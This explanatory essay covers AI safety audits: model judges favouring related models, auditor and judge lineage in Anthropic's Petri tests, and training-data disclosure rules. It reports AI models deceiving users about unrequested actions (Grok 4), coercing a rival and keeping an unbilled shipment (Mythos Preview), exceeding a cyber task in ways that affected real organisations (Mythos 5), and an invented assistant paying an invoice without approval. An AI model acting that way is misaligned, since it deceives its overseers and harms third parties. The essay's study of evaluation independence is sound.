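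Style probably matters more than names, since judges in the earlier experiments favoured their own and their students' answers without knowing who had written them. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference, so the improvement on Anthropic's test may not carry over to other kinds of bias.

The size of $a$ could also be misleading. A judge that recognises Claude's style may still attribute the output to Claude when the instructions name another author, which would make the measured difference too small. If the unacceptable actions were obvious, the judge had little room to be lenient, whichever author the instructions named.

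Anthropic could measure the rest by having people grade transcripts from Claude and from unrelated models, then checking whether Claude judges grade the Claude transcripts more generously than other transcripts to which people gave the same score. To find shared errors, it would also need to count the unacceptable actions that people caught and the Claude judges missed.

### Auditors and judges from several developers

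In the first results from Anthropic's Petri tool, in 2025, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk of 14 models, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional and acknowledged that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests.

*Petri 2.0* used a more balanced design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target with the same 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, with about the same results.

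For a Claude target, the scores divide up as follows:

| Auditor | Claude judge | GPT and Gemini judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 181 | 362 |
| GPT | 181 | 362 |

This is the same crossed design as in the new Wren test, and for a third of the scores neither the auditor nor the judge is a Claude model. If Anthropic published the four averages separately, readers could therefore estimate the auditor effect and the judge effect without further tests. Its charts combine the four into one average per target.

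Averaging the judges' scores reduces favouritism but does not remove it. Suppose every judge scores its own family 0.06 too low on Petri's scale from 0 to 1, where low is good. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each have one relative among the three judges, so their averages fall by 0.02. xAI's Grok 4 has no relative among the judges, so its average stays the same. This bias does not affect the comparison between Claude and GPT, but it slightly favours Claude over Grok.

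Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, and the evidence for this goes well beyond its scores. The researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them. Anyone can check this finding by reading the same transcripts.

Anthropic repeated this design for the Mythos Preview card, using newer auditor and judge models from the same developers. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. This is better evidence against family favouritism than the internal audit, because two of the three judges came from other companies. It is weaker evidence about the released model, because it covers an earlier version and far fewer scenarios. The judges may also make the same mistakes, as accurate models from different companies often do.

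Companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare the two companies' models directly. When Claude audits a GPT model, the auditor is unrelated to the target. But if Claude also audits a Claude model for comparison, the auditor is related to that target. A fair exchange would run both companies' auditors and judges on both companies' models, with the same seeds.

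Developers that start from open-weight models face a similar choice. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Thomson Reuters built by further training two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developers used open-weight models for jobs such as judging during development, and they report that their own models eventually outperformed these and may replace them in future versions. Anthropic used Mythos Preview as an auditor for a similar reason. A developer's most capable judge is often its own latest model, so choosing a judge for accuracy can mean choosing one more closely related to the model being tested. A Qwen judge would already be related to a Thomson model, and another Thomson model would be more closely related.

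### What outside organisations add

In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. The stated aim was to keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory so that people across the industry would trust its results. Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target in the software, so testers can adjust each on its own.

The transfer takes control of the tool away from a company whose models it tests, but it doesn't change how the models in the test are related. If Meridian audited a Claude model with a Claude auditor, a Claude judge and Anthropic's seeds, it should get about the same scores as Anthropic would. A separate organisation can choose different seeds and publish results that the developer would prefer to leave out, but it needs to use different models, or people, as the auditor and judge to avoid their biases. The same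 applies to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on material from Anthropic for its September assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied more on its own results, particularly on a task in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Success on such a task can be measured by time, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. METR wasn't paid for either assessment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries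 before METR approved the final text. Both assessments cover only the ability to do AI research, so they can't confirm the alignment audit.

Outside tests may be most useful when they cover situations the developer hasn't tried. Andon Labs put an early version of Mythos Preview in charge of a simulated vending-machine business, competing against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Under the instructions, only the most profitable competitors would keep operating. Mythos Preview made a rival dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the rival's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment it hadn't been billed for. Neither of the other models did anything comparable.

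Anthropic's audit of the final model found improvements on essentially all its safety and alignment measures. The two results may not conflict, because Andon Labs tested an earlier version, and Anthropic said it regretted that it could not provide the final one. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it had done little testing of long competitions between several models. Using a different judge in the audit would not have filled that gap, because a judge can grade only the situations it is given.

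AISI found a more serious problem in the later Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. These effects are evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the transcript, but no one could observe them until outsiders had been affected. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

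## What a safety claim should disclose about the models behind it

Anthropic chose to name the auditor and judge models in its system cards. To check whether these models are related to the target, a reader also needs to know which models wrote the target's training data. The European Union now requires developers to publish some of this information.

### What the European template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission confirms that this includes free and open-source models. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide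 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. Its section on synthetic data covers distillation, as well as training in which another model's feedback serves as the reward. The provider has to report:

- whether it created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it, and whether this was text, images, audio or video;
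- the name of each general-purpose model that generated the data, if that model is on the market, with a link to its own summary where one exists;
- information about any other generator, including the provider's own unreleased models. A general description is enough.

Providers must name a generator that is on the market, but need not name an unreleased one. The Commission says it wants to let companies find out whether others have used their models for distillation, and also to protect trade secrets.

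The form is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Someone checking a safety test will find several gaps in it:

- *Filters.* The section excludes models that clean or enrich data, so a provider can probably leave out a model that decided which conversations to keep.
- *Public datasets.* Providers report these elsewhere on the form. They must name the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of that type, but not the models that wrote them.
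- *Proportions.* A generator that wrote 1% of the data looks the same on the form as one that wrote 90%, although preference leakage grew with the generator's share.
- *Tests.* The form covers only training, so it has no place for test writers, simulated users or judges.

The company behind Wren, the invented office assistant, might not have to publish a summary. A company that modifies an existing model needs its own summary only if the change makes it the provider of a new general-purpose model, and fine-tuning on 200,000 conversations is probably too small a change. If the rule did apply, the company would have to name Rowan and the open model that supplied Wren's weights. The company could still leave out that Rowan Mini wrote the safety test and Rowan 2 graded it.

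### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose details of their training data, including the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points (Johnston, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*). They must state whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), written to comply with this law, mentions datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data". This phrase shows that the company used distillation but doesn't identify the teacher model.

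Johnston argues that the big developers aren't taking the law seriously, and reports that Anthropic's disclosure appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

Another California law, SB 53, deals with safety claims more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to name the models that wrote or graded the tests.

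### Three European summaries compared

By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 of the European summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The tracker grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method.

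Three summaries from July and August 2026 show how differently developers fill in the same form. One is from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, which also releases the Nemotron family of open models. The others are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| | NVIDIA | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
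| Generators on the market | More than 60 models, by name | GPT-5, "o-series" and "GPT-4 family" models | Three types of model, no names |
| Other generators | 11 in-house teachers, by name | Specialised internal and third-party models, no names | Unreleased Anthropic models, no names |
| Models that filtered data | A "guard model" and two "safety judge models", no names | Possibly "model-based classifiers" | Filtering and scoring, no models mentioned |
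| Tracker's grades (transparency, usefulness) | B, C+ | C+, D+ | C, D+ |

NVIDIA's list is detailed enough to help a tester choose a judge. Models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini, Mistral and several other families generated training data for Nemotron models, so judges from those families are related to a Nemotron target. No Claude model is on the list, so a Claude judge looks like a better choice.

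Even that is uncertain because of the gap for public datasets. NVIDIA also lists LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models, including early Claude models. If NVIDIA trained Nemotron on the replies as well as the users' messages, its training data also includes Claude's output. The summary gives one list for the whole Nemotron family, so a reader can't tell which generator's output was used to train which model.

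OpenAI's summary shows, unsurprisingly, that GPT-5.2 learned from earlier OpenAI models. It also mentions unnamed third-party models, which is more of a problem because readers can't rule out a link to any outside judge. According to the summary, the specialised models may generate examples for safety and evaluation, among other purposes, but it is unclear whether the same models write both training data and tests.

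Anthropic's summary discloses only that some language models wrote some of the data. Any Claude judge would belong to the same family as Opus 5, but the summary doesn't show whether that judge, or one from another company, also wrote training data for Opus 5.

Anthropic's summary includes the model's release date, as the rules require. OpenAI published the first version of its summary more than seven months after releasing GPT-5.2 and three days before fines became possible.

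These problems are common. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the summaries as very hard to find and often vague, including about synthetic data. The AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Many model cards, which describe a model, its training and its test results, contain little about synthetic data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which mentions only "AI-generated synthetic data". The Claude 4 system card refers to data that Anthropic generated internally. Based on that card, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Anthropic the point for disclosing how it acquires data. A developer can therefore earn that point without naming the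 model that generated its synthetic data.

NVIDIA's model cards give much more detail. The August card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA, 2026) has a table of synthetic datasets that lists each one's size, source material and generator where NVIDIA discloses them. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 generated 35 billion tokens of fact-seeking data from a dataset called FineWiki. The table is very close to what an investigator needs to draw a lineage graph.

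The cards also differ from the European summary, which may be mistaken. They list GPT-5 and two older NVIDIA models, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, as generators, but the summary leaves out all three. An investigator should therefore compare a developer's documents with one another, even when one of them looks complete.

Such detail can also help readers assess other developers' models. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-v2.1 among the training data for Apertus 1.5, an open model. NVIDIA's card describes that collection as partly rephrased and translated by models, and lists Qwen3-30B-A3B as the generator of several such datasets. Apertus was therefore probably trained on text generated by Qwen, so a tester should be cautious about using a Qwen model to judge it.

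The August card also raises questions about NVIDIA's own scores. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 6.7 billion tokens of practice tasks, using the "train splits" of dozens of benchmarks as source material. One of these benchmarks is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its standard release has no separate training questions and labels the whole benchmark "train". The source material may therefore include questions from GPQA Diamond, on which the card reports a score of 75.4%. If so, the practice tasks could contain semantic duplicates of the test questions.

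NVIDIA's (2026) March model card for Nemotron 3 Super likewise lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, among its training datasets, and reports a score of 60.5% on that test. NVIDIA may have used the benchmark only to monitor progress or remove overlaps, but the listing is a good reason to ask how it was used. Concluding that NVIDIA's data is worse than other developers' would be unfair, because a developer that describes its training data in one line gives readers no entries to question.

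The generator's identity matters for safety because a model can pick up traits from data that never mentions them. According to the model cards, NVIDIA found that some of its teacher models occasionally wrote text that favoured particular political entities or nationalistic narratives, and it removed such text with keyword filters. The finished model could still pick up the slant, so an evaluator who knows which teachers were used can test for it.

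NVIDIA's tables have gaps too. In March, the generator column had a dash for several of the company's own datasets, including a Minesweeper game, and in August it had "Undisclosed" for the same datasets. A dash could mean that no model was involved, that nobody knew, or that NVIDIA didn't want to say. A useful disclosure distinguishes between "none", "unknown" and "withheld".

A standard format would make these disclosures easier for software to read, though developers could still leave information out. SPDX, a format for listing software components, has had a version for AI since 2024, with standard labels for the data a model was trained and tested on. Hugging Face model pages have similar fields for the base model and training datasets.

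### A lineage statement for safety claims

No law or standard combines the training side with the testing side. The statement proposed here is a synthesis, which takes its fields from the European form, NVIDIA's cards and the checks that researchers have tested. A developer would attach it to each important safety claim and report:

1. *The claim.* The exact version of the target, the score with its margin of error, and the number of test items.
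2. *The training.* For each stage, the starting weights, the exact version of each generator and filter, and each generator's approximate share of the data. For public datasets, this includes whoever generated them, if known. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the dates of use belong here too.
3. *The test.* Who wrote the instructions and scenarios, who played the user, who supplied any answer key, and whether a model's answers decided which items to keep.
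4. *The grading.* The exact version of each judge, and how many answers people graded.
5. *Shared ancestors.* Every known model that is upstream of both the target and a test writer, simulated user or judge, plus any family links.
6. *Independence checks.* Which checks the developer ran, with their results, including the ones that found nothing.
7. *Gaps.* What is unknown, what the developer has withheld and why, and who has seen the withheld part.

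For Wren, the company could replace its announcement of 96% with this:

| Wren lineage statement (invented case) | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wren 1.0 acts safely in about 79% of 500 scenarios (95% interval 74–84%) |
| Starting weights | An open model; its own training data is unknown |
| Generator | Rowan, May version: 200,000 conversations, all of the fine-tuning data |
| Filter | None |
| Test writer and simulated user | Larch |
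| Grading | People graded 200 transcripts; Alder graded all 500 |
| Shared ancestors | None known for Larch or Alder |
| Comparison with related models | Wren passed 95% when Rowan Mini wrote the scenarios and Rowan 2 graded them. Wren learned from Rowan, as did Rowan Mini, and Rowan 2 is from Rowan's family |
| Check for undeclared links | Neither Larch nor Alder writes unusually like Rowan; this doesn't rule out a link |
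| Search for semantic duplicates | Not yet done for Larch's scenarios |
| Known fault | Wren has paid an invoice without approval when a customer didn't reply |
| Withheld | The conversations and Rowan's instructions, for commercial reasons; the scenarios, so that nobody trains on them. An auditor has seen all three |

The company already had most of this information. A developer that skipped the expensive parts, the human grades and the second test, could still fill in the other rows. A reader would then at least know that the test writer, the simulated user and the judge were all related to Wren.

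### Objections and replies

Developers may object that their choice of generators is a trade secret. The EU already has a compromise for generators on the market, under which providers publish the names but keep the exact mix of data private. The names of the judge and the test writer are even less sensitive, because a competitor can learn very little from them about how to train a model.

The objection is stronger for unreleased teachers. NVIDIA's list shows that it trained separate teachers for chat, search, competitive coding and other skills, which is a useful hint for competitors. A company that makes its money by selling access to its models may have more to lose from such hints than a chipmaker does. But it could identify each teacher with a label such as "teacher A, fine-tuned from our previous release", which is enough for the shared-ancestor check and reveals much less.

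A developer that broke a provider's ban on distillation risks a lawsuit if it names the teacher model and possibly a European fine if it doesn't, so it will be tempted to write something vague. No disclosure format can remove that temptation, but the developer can make its safety claim depend much less on which model was the teacher by having people write the scenarios and grade the transcripts.

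Some chains are too long to trace, or end in a model that nobody has documented. NVIDIA's August card says Microsoft's Phi-4 generated datasets totaling about 630 billion tokens, but the tracker gives Phi-4's summary a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The card also names OpenAI's GPT-OSS models many times. The tracker found no summary for those models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which model's outputs they were trained on.

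This is a good reason not to demand a complete lineage. Each developer can report its direct sources, link to their documentation, which is how the European form is meant to work, and say where the documentation ends. If a developer also knows what those sources were trained on, it should report that too, because preference leakage was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. Developers can focus mostly on the generators that supplied a large share of the data and on any link to the judge or the test writer.

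The most practical worry is that disclosure helps people train for the test. Someone who knows which model is the judge can adjust their own model's style to score higher, and if they also know which model wrote the test, they can use it to generate thousands of practice scenarios. One team in the TREC search evaluation has already tuned its results to a model judge.

Keeping the judge models secret offers little protection when a developer tests its own models, since the developer already knows which judges it is using. When many companies take the same test, the organisers can name the judges after publishing the results and use different ones next time. In both kinds of test, whoever runs it should keep the scenarios private. Secrecy about the judges is also limited because only a few models are good enough for the role, so a determined developer could practise on all of them.

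### Confidential disclosure to an auditor

A developer with good reasons not to publish some details could show the full statement to an outside auditor. The auditor would compare the training records with the models used in the test, then publicly label each judge and test writer "related", "no known relation", or "unknown". The label "no known relation" reveals almost nothing about the teacher, but "related" narrows down which model it could be. A developer that wants to keep the teacher secret would therefore do better to choose an unrelated judge from the start, which would also improve the test.

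The EU already has part of such a system. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The Office could therefore ask which models served as judges and test writers, even though the public form doesn't cover them.

An auditor can still miss a generator that the developer leaves out of its records. The auditor may find some omissions by checking bills from other AI companies, and others by running behavioural tests for undeclared lineage. The published result should therefore state which records the auditor saw, which tests it ran, who paid for the work and whether the developer could edit the text.
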